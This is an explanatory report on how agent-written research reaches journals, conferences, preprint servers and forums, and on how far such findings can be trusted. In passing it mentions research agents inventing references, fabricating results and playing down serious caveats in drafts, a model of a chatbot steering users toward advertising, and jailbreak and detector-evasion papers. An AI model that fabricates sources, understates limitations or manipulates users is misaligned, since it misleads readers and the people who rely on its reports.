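A company can bear consequences better than an AI system can, because it can be sued and can lose money and reputation. But it is still a poor substitute for named people, because no individual's reputation depends on the paper and readers don't know whom to ask about it. The ACM does not currently permit collective authorship, so it would not accept "OpenAI" as a byline.

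The same post suggests that once a company releases a model to the public, the model becomes a tool, and an outsider who solves a problem with it need not list the company. The same proof could then have the byline "OpenAI" if it was produced before the release and the name of whoever typed the prompt if it was produced after. This difference makes sense if a byline shows who is responsible, but it is odd if a byline shows who had the ideas.

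Anthropic, by contrast, had announced its own disproof of the conjecture behind the problem with "Claude" as the author, according to a reader's comment under the post. Anthropic can do this in its own announcements, but a journal that follows COPE would not accept Claude as an author.

Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that four theoretical physicists added Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author of a February 2026 preprint "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which they credited with the key breakthrough. arXiv does not accept AI authors, so Weil's name mostly serves to give the model credit it could not formally receive. The physicists had discussed the problem with the model and then spent a week checking its solution, so a reader with a question should probably write to them.

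In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. It appeared under the name of Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares the process to the way "a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student in some fields". He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. Claude is named only in the acknowledgments at the end of the article.

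Using AI is more common than being open about it, as Goldstein is. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) gives Max Noichl's estimate that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The figure depends on the detection software and its settings, and includes much lighter uses than Goldstein's.

The article does rather well on accountability, since Goldstein chose the thesis, knows the arguments and has a reputation to lose. But he compares Claude to a PhD student, and a PhD student would have expected to be named on the byline. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) reports that the article's editor told critics it was "a reasonable question" whether journals should require more prominent disclosure. Goldstein defended the method by its results, saying that he wants to discover important new truths and thinks good use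 of AI produces more of them.

Less than two weeks later, the journal banned AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes Seth Lazar, an associate editor, who reasoned that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few other ways to identify talent. This reason has nothing to do with accountability. It would apply even if Goldstein could defend every sentence, because the article would still be weak evidence of how well he writes philosophy unaided.

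The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* is also cautious, because its policy treats philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding and not just at producing truths (BJPS 2026). This reason applies better to a philosophy essay than to, say, a measurement of how often a model deceives its users, which is useful to readers even if nobody gained understanding by writing it up.

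### The Leiden Declaration and its critics

Mathematicians have argued most openly about credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", the declaration reserves credit and responsibility for people. It holds only human authors responsible for a proof's correctness and citations, and says they should disclose the tools they used.

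The Declaration's signatories also worry about the mathematicians whose work the models learned from. Models often fail to cite the work they draw on, so crediting a model in the byline may hide the people whose ideas it used. This is a good reason to search hard for a proof's sources, but it does not make the person who prompted the model the discoverer of the proof.

OpenAI used that point when it released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Quick clarification on authorship* reproduces the company's statement that "claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent what happened. According to the statement, the arguments came from the AI. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, and they take responsibility for their correctness.

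One of the Declaration's authors complained privately that this was a clever and political way to take "all responsibility and no credit". In practice OpenAI does get credit, since praise for its model is good advertising. Its statement is still more informative than a conventional byline, because it separates who produced the arguments from who answers for them. *Quick clarification on authorship*, which defends the Declaration, concedes that its position on authorship is a political statement and does not follow from the concept of an author. The post also points out that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish any of the ten results in an ACM journal.

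Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the document protects the culture of mathematics more than its values. Bachman agrees that developers must fix missing citations, but expects credit for human work to fade anyway. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly rather than the older results behind them, so as machine proofs multiply, human work will be further removed from new results and cited less. Bachman thinks this loss of credit may be a necessary tradeoff for faster progress, and wants mathematicians to invent new ways to recognise what people contribute.

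In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the mathematics profession to move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records, and to judge job candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examination. If universities did this, a byline would matter less to a career, and researchers would have less reason to hide an agent's work. Journals would also have less need to reject a paper like Goldstein's to protect their role in spotting talent, although they would still need a person who could answer for the paper.

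## How does agent-generated work enter the published record?

Since publishers want a person to take responsibility for each paper, most agent-generated research reaches readers under human names. A researcher who signs an agent's paper can send it to a journal or conference, or post it on a preprint server. A few venues also openly invite papers by AI systems. How much checking a paper gets depends a lot on where the researcher submits it.

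### Ordinary peer review

Yamada and colleagues ran the best-documented test of whether an agent's paper could pass ordinary peer review. In 2025 they sent three manuscripts by the AI Scientist to a workshop on the limitations of deep learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The conference leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which, and they could opt out of reviewing any paper that might be AI-generated.

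One of the three manuscripts received review scores of 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. It reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's theme. The other two manuscripts fell short of the threshold.

The paper passed the workshop's peer review but never entered its record, because Yamada and colleagues withdrew all three manuscripts after the reviews, as they had decided in advance. They did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on how to disclose and evaluate it. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* slightly overstates the outcome by reporting that the workshop accepted the paper; the organisers said only that they would in all likelihood have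 accepted it. The team reprinted the full text in the supplement to their *Nature* article, so anyone who cites it from there is citing supplementary material from a study by eight people rather than a workshop paper.

The test was also fairly easy, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each manuscript had a 70% chance of acceptance, the probability of at least one success would have been about 97%, and two successes would have been the most likely result. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted by Scientific American, thought a mediocre graduate student could have done as well. Yamada and colleagues' own reviewers agreed that one paper was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

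Passing review once is weak evidence that a paper is good, because reviewers often disagree. Yamada and colleagues cite an experiment at another machine learning conference, NeurIPS, in which two independent committees judged the same papers. By their figures, one committee accepted about 17% of the papers that the other rejected. This disagreement matters more when papers are cheap to produce. Jeff Clune, one of the team, put the cost of an AI Scientist paper at around $140. Ten weak papers would therefore cost about $1,400, and if each had an independent 17% chance of acceptance, the chance of getting at least one accepted would be about 84%.

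Zochi, a research agent built by the company Intology, had a paper accepted in 2025 for the main proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Intology's *Zochi Publishes a Paper* gives the conference's acceptance rate for the previous year as 21.3% and says the paper's final score put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. Because the paper is about jailbreaking, it is agent-generated work in the peer-reviewed literature on AI safety.

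According to Intology, people gave Zochi only the general subject. The system chose a direction, designed a method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People made the figures, formatted citations and fixed small errors. They also checked all the results and code before submission and wrote the replies to the reviewers. People therefore did part of the peer review process that Intology says Zochi passed "independently".

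*Tempest* (2025) lists two authors, Andy Zhou and Ron Arel of Intology. The company recommends naming AI systems in the acknowledgements, not as authors. Reference lists don't include acknowledgements, so a researcher could easily cite the paper without knowing that an agent did most of the work. This is not too bad for accountability, since people checked the results and their names are on the paper. But the account of who did what comes from Intology, which had an interest in making the human share look small because it was about to offer the agent, Zochi, to the public.

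Another group, the Autoscience Institute, says that ICLR workshops accepted papers by its system before the AI Scientist's attempt. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must say how they used AI. Sui also admitted that journals and conferences usually lack reliable tools for detecting AI contributions. Such rules therefore mostly stop people who are honest about their use of AI.

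Reviewers miss even some obvious signs of unchecked AI output. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined every paper from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Most were from 2025, and about half were from EMNLP 2025. An invented reference suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, but it doesn't prove that an agent wrote the paper, since a person may have asked a chatbot for sources.

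### What happened at Agents4Science

Unlike Intology, Agents4Science listed an AI system as first author on every paper. Its *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) presents the conference as a low-risk place to work out norms for AI's part in research.

The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the remaining 253 on a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. No human expert reviewed the other 174. The organisers then used both kinds of review to choose 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions. This is close to the ACL rate that Intology quotes, but an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the submissions were.

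The AI reviewers disagreed widely. Bianchi and colleagues report that GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. On the 79 papers that people also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human score by 0.91 points on average and Gemini by 2.73, more than half the range of the scale. Because the cut-off applied to the average score, a 6 from Gemini could get a paper past it even if the other two gave the paper a 3. Gemini called one submission "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it reported only the positive results. The AI reviewers also found real mistakes. One noticed that a paper's text and table gave different values for the same statistic.

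Papers self-rated D at all four stages, meaning that AI did at least 95% of the work, made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. They may be right, but only about seven of the accepted papers were fully AI-driven. If such papers had done as well as the rest, there would have been about eleven, and a shortfall of four could easily be chance. The broader group, in which AI did most of the work at every stage, made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances. Even if the gap for fully AI-driven papers is real, it doesn't show that human help improved the work, since researchers who spend longer with an agent may also choose better questions.

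All of these figures come from the authors' own ratings, and "95% of a data analysis" could refer to the lines of code, the hours of work or the decisions that mattered. Only 16.7% of accepted papers used a specialised research agent, and most of the others relied on general-purpose commercial models. Two papers could therefore both have a D rating even though one came from a system that ran alone overnight and the other from a long chat in which a person asked for each next step.

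The references are easier to check than the letters. The organisers' software searched the web for each reference, using its title and other details. It found nothing suspicious in 111 papers, about 44% of the submissions, and flagged at least one reference in each of the rest. Some flags may be false alarms, because a search can miss an obscure report. A real reference may also fail to support the sentence it follows. Some authors warned of similar problems on their own forms, and one wrote that many references were invented or "only loosely related" to the paper. These figures cover all the complete submissions, so the 48 accepted papers may have fewer problems.

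The conference is an excellent source for studying AI-written research, because the organisers released the papers, reviews and disclosure forms for both accepted and rejected work. Acceptance is some evidence that a paper's findings are reliable, but less than acceptance at a good conference usually provides. It means that three AI reviewers gave the paper a high enough average score and that at least one human expert read it.

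The organisers cite three of the accepted papers in their report and, like Trehan and Chopra, list them under human names, such as "Terragni, S. et al."

### Preprint servers

Because alignment researchers rely heavily on preprints, arXiv's rules probably matter more to the field than any conference's. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, but don't peer-review it.

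arXiv has refused to list AI systems as authors since January 2023. UKSG (2023) reproduces its reasons, which are the familiar one about responsibility and the fact that a program cannot agree to arXiv's terms and conditions. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them, and has to report any significant use of generative AI. The policy does not set a maximum share of the work that AI may do. An agent-generated paper can therefore appear on arXiv if a person signs it and discloses the agent's role. But arXiv also requires a submission to be the author's original work, and someone who typed a one-line prompt would have trouble claiming that.

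Since then arXiv has added restrictions, mainly to cope with the number of papers. Under a practice announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section considers review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. The restriction does not affect ordinary research papers. 404 Media quotes arXiv as explaining that generative AI had made papers without new results especially "fast and easy to write". The Decoder points out that arXiv had never officially accepted either type, though moderators used to let some through.

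This restriction depends on the type of paper, not on who wrote it. An agent that runs an experiment on deception can have its report posted without peer review, as long as a person signs it. The same agent's survey of the literature on deception needs peer review first, and so does a human researcher's argument about why deception is dangerous. Alignment has always relied on such arguments, so the restriction hinders the field somewhat even when no AI is involved.

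In January 2026 arXiv also began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from someone who has already published there, even if they have an academic email address. This makes it harder for a person with no connection to a field to post an agent's work in it, although they need only one endorser.

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, wrote that the ban applies only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" of this. His examples were invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes or a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. 404 Media described the ban more broadly, as a penalty for "obviously AI-generated work".

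The ban would not apply to a paper written entirely by an agent if its human authors had checked it properly, but one invented reference could trigger it for a paper written almost entirely by a person. That seems right, because false references harm readers and machine-written text in itself does not. The ban would have been a serious problem for many people at Agents4Science. If the software's flags were correct, more than half of the complete submissions there contained the kind of evidence Dietterich listed first.

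arXiv may not be able to apply the rule consistently. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reports doubts about whether arXiv's staff could police so many submissions. After the one-year ban, an author may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because *HalluCitation Matters* found many invented references in papers at such venues.

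The latest restriction is a cap. Since 1 October 2026, a person may make two new submissions per calendar month and have no more than three active at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the numbers behind it:

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions to arXiv took about eight years to double and then doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. Dietterich, quoted by Gault (2026), blames a fairly small group of authors who send in many poor papers, and says this can make other people's papers wait for days or weeks.

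A researcher whose five agents each finish a paper every two days would have 75 papers in a 30-day month, but under its limit arXiv would consider only two. The researcher would then have to decide which two were worth posting, a judgement readers would otherwise have to make for themselves.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have rather than to how much science people are doing. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. Avasthi concedes that the pressure is real, since submissions to arXiv's AI category have grown more than sixfold in two years. The objection is fair in the case of a careful researcher with five good results in October. But if moderators don't sort the papers, other researchers will have to.

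The cap may also be easy to avoid. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns submitting. It also does not affect the many people who submit only once or twice a month, even if an agent writes everything they post. In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total includes submissions that arXiv may have later rejected.

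According to its director, Cohen (2026), the social science preprint server SocArXiv stopped taking new papers about AI for around three months from November 2025, apart from some empirical studies of AI in society. It wanted to ease the pressure on moderators, gain time to write an AI policy, and encourage people writing about AI to submit elsewhere. The pause applied to papers about AI regardless of who wrote them, so it would have covered a person's paper on testing a model for deception but not an agent's paper about housing. For alignment researchers, a pause like this is a bigger obstacle than a ban on AI authors.

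The preprint servers bioRxiv (biology) and medRxiv (medicine) screen papers before posting them but, like arXiv, do not peer-review them. In December 2022, medRxiv posted one of the earliest papers with an AI author, a study that tested ChatGPT on questions from the US medical licensing exam and listed ChatGPT as an author. The journal that later published the study removed ChatGPT from the byline. The preprint and the journal version therefore list different authors, so the byline a reader sees depends on which version a later paper cites.

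### Venues built for AI-written papers

Researchers who reach arXiv's cap, or who want to credit the agent openly, can use a venue designed for AI-written work. aiXiv accepts research proposals and papers from both AI systems and people, and its reviewers include AI agents. The Journal for AI Generated Papers is another such venue. AgentRxiv is mainly for agents, which upload reports to a shared server and search it for earlier results to build on. In Project Rachel, researchers published papers online under the name of an invented AI scholar, without using a special venue.

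An author who cites a paper from one of these platforms needs to know whether the text will stay available and whether anyone competent has checked it. A DOI helps only with the first, since a platform could assign one to every paper on arrival, including those its reviewers later reject.

Citation indexes also differ in how they select papers. Google Scholar's software crawls the web and adds documents that look like scholarly papers, whereas a board of experts decides which journals Scopus includes. A paper from a new AI venue could therefore collect citations in Google Scholar for years without appearing in Scopus. If agents also wrote the papers that cite it, even a high citation count would not mean that any person had read it.

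## What do alignment journals and forums accept?

Alignment researchers also have their own venues, run by people who know the field. The newest is the Alignment Journal. In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum do not require peer review, but they have rules about who may post and what AI may write.

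### The Alignment Journal

Eight senior editors make the Alignment Journal's scholarly decisions, two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run its operations, and philanthropic donors fund the journal. The people involved have had different dealings with AI-written work. Seth Lazar, a philosopher and senior editor, explained why *Philosophy & Public Affairs* banned AI-authored content. Geoffrey Irving, an adviser, co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that relies heavily on automation for its alignment research.

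The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" would qualify. They reject several common kinds of paper without review, including new benchmarks, training techniques judged mainly by performance, and attacks or defences that do not engage with theory.

Much of the agent-generated alignment research so far would struggle to get past these limits, whoever signed it. Anthropic's automated researchers wrote mini-papers about training methods they had scored on benchmarks. Zochi's *Tempest* is about jailbreaking, so it would need a theoretical contribution as well as a successful attack. *The Consistency Confound* has a better chance, because the editors would like more negative results. Its main point, that uniform refusals hide attacks from the detector, is also fairly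 general, but the editors might want an argument that covers more than one version of the detector.

A paper within the scope has to meet three criteria:

- **Correctness.** Its claims must be worthy of belief, and serious caveats must be prominent, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** It must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems. A higher benchmark score is not enough, but a good synthesis of known results can be.
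- **Value.** It should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

None of these criteria depends on who or what wrote the paper. But the rule about caveats could be hard for research agents to follow, since early drafts of *The Consistency Confound* played down serious limitations until people intervened. The value criterion is harder to meet with many similar papers, because a researcher who submits ten can't plausibly say that each is what some colleague most needs to read.

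Reviewing is also expensive. The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers, and its founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. One scale they have proposed would pay a reviewer $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work, with bonuses for speed. They compare the $3,000 with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical American research paper. Generating an AI Scientist paper costs around $140, so reviewing one would cost about 20 times as much.

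The journal can therefore review agents' papers only if editors first reject most of the weak ones. Riedel expects editors to reject weak papers, "whether AI-generated or otherwise", by hand in the short term, and says the open question is how soon they will need automated tools. The founders have considered software that would return a flawed submission to its authors, who could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems. This would discourage busy people from submitting careless drafts, but it would discourage people with agents much less, because an agent could revise the paper in minutes.

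The journal publishes each accepted paper with the authors' abstract and a second abstract by a reviewer, now called a review summary on the journal's site. The reviewer takes one to three paragraphs to explain the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. Authors do not have to agree with the review summary, but they may withdraw the paper if they cannot get it changed. The founders tried reviewer-written abstracts on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, and found very little conflict between authors and reviewers.

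Such a summary would be useful to anyone thinking of citing an agent's paper, because readers learn from an ordinary acceptance only that the paper passed review. The editors want the summary to include a warning when the authors have not shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work. They have not asked reviewers to record how much of the research an AI did, though a reviewer could presumably include that as a caveat.

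The Alignment Journal is archival, so what it publishes is the version of record. It plans to issue DOIs, and it promised in its first announcement to keep accepted papers online whatever happened to the project. Authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference. The editors will consider a substantial expansion of a workshop or conference paper, such as one with new theoretical results, but adding a few experiments or previously omitted proofs would not be enough.

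### Using AI and being an author

The Alignment Journal's AI policy, which its founders describe as tentative, would let authors, reviewers and editors use AI tools freely. Everyone remains responsible for the claims they make "as products of their own judgement". Repeating an AI's mistake is as serious as repeating a false claim heard from a colleague. Reviewers must tick a box to disclose AI use, and everyone in the review discussion can see the answer.

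The policy does not require the same disclosure from authors, so a reader might learn that a paper was mostly an agent's work only if its authors volunteered it. Editors may see results from AI-text detectors, because the founders think that text easily recognised as mostly AI-generated still tends to be poor. A flagged paper would get a closer look, but the flag would not be grounds for rejection.

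All of this concerns people who use AI. The policy does not address whether an AI system may be an author, or how much of the research a person must have done. The reference to people's "own judgement" suggests the founders had human authors in mind. The ACM would not allow a person who had only checked an agent's paper to be its author, but the journal has not said whether it would.

A separate rule probably excludes papers whose only listed author is an AI. Every submission must already be available, with its authors' names, on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. arXiv does not accept AI authors, so a paper signed only by Claude could not meet this requirement unless one of the other four servers took it. This is an inference from the journal's and arXiv's rules, and the journal has not announced it as a policy.

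The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server does not permit. These most likely include position papers and literature reviews in computer science, which arXiv considers only after peer review. Without an exception, the journal would be waiting for an arXiv posting that itself depends on peer review. An AI byline seems to be a different case, because "paper types" most naturally means kinds of article, not kinds of author, but the editors could read it more broadly.

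arXiv requires authors to report significant use of generative AI, so a paper posted there should include a disclosure even though the journal does not require one. A careful reader may have to check the preprint as well as the published version.

### Rules at conferences and other journals

Machine learning conferences also publish safety research, and some of their new rules in 2026 concerned the use of AI in reviewing. According to the Alignment Journal's founders, ICML 2026 asked authors and reviewers to choose between two policies. One banned language models altogether, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews but not for judging the work. The conference then matched papers with reviewers based on their choices. These policies cover reviewing, so they do not determine how much of a paper an agent may write.

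AAAI-26, another large AI conference, went further and gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI had changed their evaluation. These results suggest that AI reviews could help the Alignment Journal more with checking correctness than with judging insight or value.

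Some journals limit the amount of AI-generated text. A checklist for authors in the Public Knowledge Project's *Submissions* allows at most 30% of the content to be AI-generated "without human modification" and requires every author to have read every word. A person could easily get around the percentage limit by changing one word in each sentence. The limit also applies only to text, so a paper could meet it even if an agent had run every experiment. The requirement to read every word is probably more useful, though it is hard to check.

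### Mirror, a journal by and for machines

A paper that the Alignment Journal would reject might suit *Mirror*, an automated journal of interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). According to the journal's description of itself, reprinted in the Living Library's *Mirror*, language models carry out and write all the research, which is about language models. Many of the papers break a model's behaviour down into the internal operations that produce it, but the journal also welcomes behavioural studies and theoretical work.

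*Mirror*'s founders argue that AI is already speeding up research on making AI more capable, so research on understanding AI will fall behind unless it is automated too. They intend the journal for both human and AI readers. People have time for only the most important or surprising papers, whereas an AI system can absorb thousands of small findings, including ones that confirm earlier results. The founders hope that publishing these findings on the open web will make them training data for future systems that do interpretability, safety and alignment research.

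The Alignment Journal and *Mirror* have nearly opposite criteria. The Alignment Journal's editors decline reports of findings from inside a model unless the reports include a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They also want each paper to be worth a researcher's limited time. *Mirror* values papers that few people would read. There is a decent case for this, since confirming someone else's result is useful but brings little credit, which an agent does not need.

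The plan to supply training data is riskier. A reader can follow a citation to the paper and check it for mistakes or a retraction. A model trained on a false claim often cannot identify its source, and a later retraction does not remove the claim from the model. If the model is then used for alignment research, its work may build on the mistake without citing anything. *Mirror* therefore needs good checks before publication even more than an ordinary journal does.

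Some researchers are working on checks of this kind. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls interpretability "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and can test cause and effect. Tan thinks the main difficulty shifted in 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Tan's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings generalise. Anyone who wants to cite a *Mirror* paper for a claim about a model should look for evidence of all three.

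### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Posts on the two forums often serve as informal papers. LessWrong tightened its rules on AI writing in 2026. Anything that counts as language model output must now go in a collapsible section or in a visibly separate block labelled with the model's name. Software scores the rest of the text for signs of AI writing, and the site automatically rejects a post that scores too high, even from an established user.

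The definition of AI output depends on who wrote the words:

| How the post came about | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it and a model edited it lightly | No |
| A person wrote it, using facts and arguments developed with a model's help | No |
| A person wrote it and a model rewrote much of it | Yes |
| A model wrote it and a person edited it | Yes |
| A model wrote all of it | Yes |

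Code does not need a label either. So a post apparently needs no label if an agent designs and runs an experiment and a person describes the results in their own words, but it does need one if a person does all the research and has a model rewrite the report. For someone who wants to cite the experiment, a label would be more useful in the first case.

LessWrong's moderators had a different purpose. They want a post to be testimony, a reliable guide to what its author thinks. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, it doesn't help much to learn that a model wrote the sentence and that the author, on reflection, isn't confident. Schwitzgebel has a similar worry, that people approve sentences they would not have written. The moderators' concern applies whether or not a model has beliefs, because the words would mislead readers about the author's views even if another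 person had written them.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that the rule treated very different uses of AI alike. Nanda often dictates a full draft, has a model turn it into prose in a similar style, and edits the result. Read literally, the rule would have required labels on several of Nanda's widely read posts, and readers might have skipped them as low-quality AI text. Nanda suggested that authors could instead declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. A member of the site's team replied that people, including respected users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true. But the team considered lightly edited dictation acceptable and said that Nanda's posts would not have triggered the detector. How the rule applies in practice therefore depends partly on the moderators' judgement.

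LessWrong introduced a separate rule for AI agents in 2025 and kept it in 2026. An agent may co-author the text and submit the post, but the primary author must be an existing human account, and that person must put substantial thought, effort and time into the post and vouch for the result. This rule requires more human work than the Alignment Journal's tentative policy, since a quick check and a signature would not be enough.

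As an exception, an agent may post without a human collaborator if it has information that is not widely known and believes, after careful consideration, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This applies even if someone wants the information kept secret. The exception seems intended more for whistleblowing than for research, because the moderators say it is more likely to apply to an AI whose existence is not public. An agent with an ordinary result about jailbreaks would still need a human collaborator.

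The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, has no separate rule about AI writing. But the forum shares its accounts and database with LessWrong, and all forum posts automatically appear on LessWrong, so LessWrong's rules presumably apply. The forum is more selective than LessWrong. In 2021, 50 to 100 members could post directly, and other people's submissions went through a review that took up to three days. Members can also promote a LessWrong post to the forum. Promotion is some evidence that an established researcher found the post worthwhile, but the researcher may not have checked its experiments.

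The EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism community, adopted a looser policy in July 2026. Its moderators enforce disclosure of AI use and make low-quality posts less visible, but let readers decide whether to read AI-generated text. They had noticed many posts that looked good at first but contained almost no ideas.

### The Liz Lemma papers

A LessWrong user has shared a batch of alignment papers written by an AI agent. The user gave an automated research assistant called Liz Lemma two papers, one about advertising in chatbots and one about incomplete contracts and alignment, and it produced four new papers in about 30 minutes. The user then had it respond to well-known alignment papers on subjects such as debate between AI systems and learning from human feedback. The forum post introduces the finished papers, which are on a separate website with automated review scores.

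One of the first four, "Query Steering", is about a chatbot that can ask a user one of two questions. One question would help the user more, and the other would earn more from advertising. According to the paper, the chatbot will choose the profitable question when

Δ*V* ≤ *w*Δ*B*

where Δ*V* is how much the user loses by getting the less helpful question, Δ*B* is the extra revenue, and *w* is how much the chatbot cares about revenue. Suppose the user loses 2 units of value and the company gains 5. With *w* at 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.5 and the chatbot steers the user towards the advertisement. With *w* at 0.3 it is 1.5, and the chatbot asks the helpful question.

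If the chatbot simply maximises the user's value plus *w* times the revenue, the formula is correct, but it only restates the assumption that the chatbot picks whichever question has the higher total. The formula would pass the Alignment Journal's test of surviving the loss of any particular model, and this part of the paper would probably meet the correctness criterion. To offer insight, the rest of the paper would need to show something less obvious, such as how an outsider could estimate *w* from a chatbot's behaviour.

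The user acknowledged the papers' weaknesses, including unrealistic assumptions and conclusions that do not follow, and argued only that they had some positive expected value. That may be true of the batch, but a citation points to a particular paper. As a remedy, the user suggested that voters could pick the best papers, annotators could request revisions, and a committee could approve the results. People or AI systems could do each job. If people did them, most of the work would go into selecting and correcting papers that took half an hour to produce, and the committee members would be the first people able to vouch for them.

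## How far can agent-generated findings be trusted?

A committee reviewing the Liz Lemma papers could verify the algebra in a few minutes. It would need far longer to decide whether real chatbots weigh advertising revenue against their users' interests in the way the papers assume, and its members might still disagree. The harder a claim is to check, the more readers depend on whoever produced it. Proofs are the easiest to check, then experiments that others can rerun, then measurements that depend on someone's judgement, and finally conceptual arguments.

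### Proofs

If an agent writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before it. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a proof that passes is as reliable as one by a top mathematician, even if the same agent often fabricates experimental results. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that their agent swarms produced several computer-checked results.

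A proof checker such as Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what readers take it to mean. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. But most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without an outside force, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out. Anyone who cited the proof for that version would be wrong, although the proof is correct. A person still has to read the theorem and its definitions, which is much less work than reading a 166-page report.

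In alignment, the theorem is often further from the claim it is used to support. Suppose an agent proves that an AI system unsure of what people want will always let them switch it off. The theorem holds for any system that meets its assumptions, but checking the proof in Lean cannot establish whether a language model meets them. A later paper could cite the proof as support for the theorem, whoever wrote it, but would need other evidence to apply the theorem to a real model.

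### Experiments that others can rerun

Readers have to take more on trust in an experimental report than in a proof, but other people can repeat the experiment, and whoever runs the agents can add tests the agents don't know about. Chen and colleagues added several such tests when their automated researchers, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models.

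They measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved on a benchmark:

improvement = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a deception benchmark has made half of the possible improvement. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the improvements. That mean is zero if any one improvement is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

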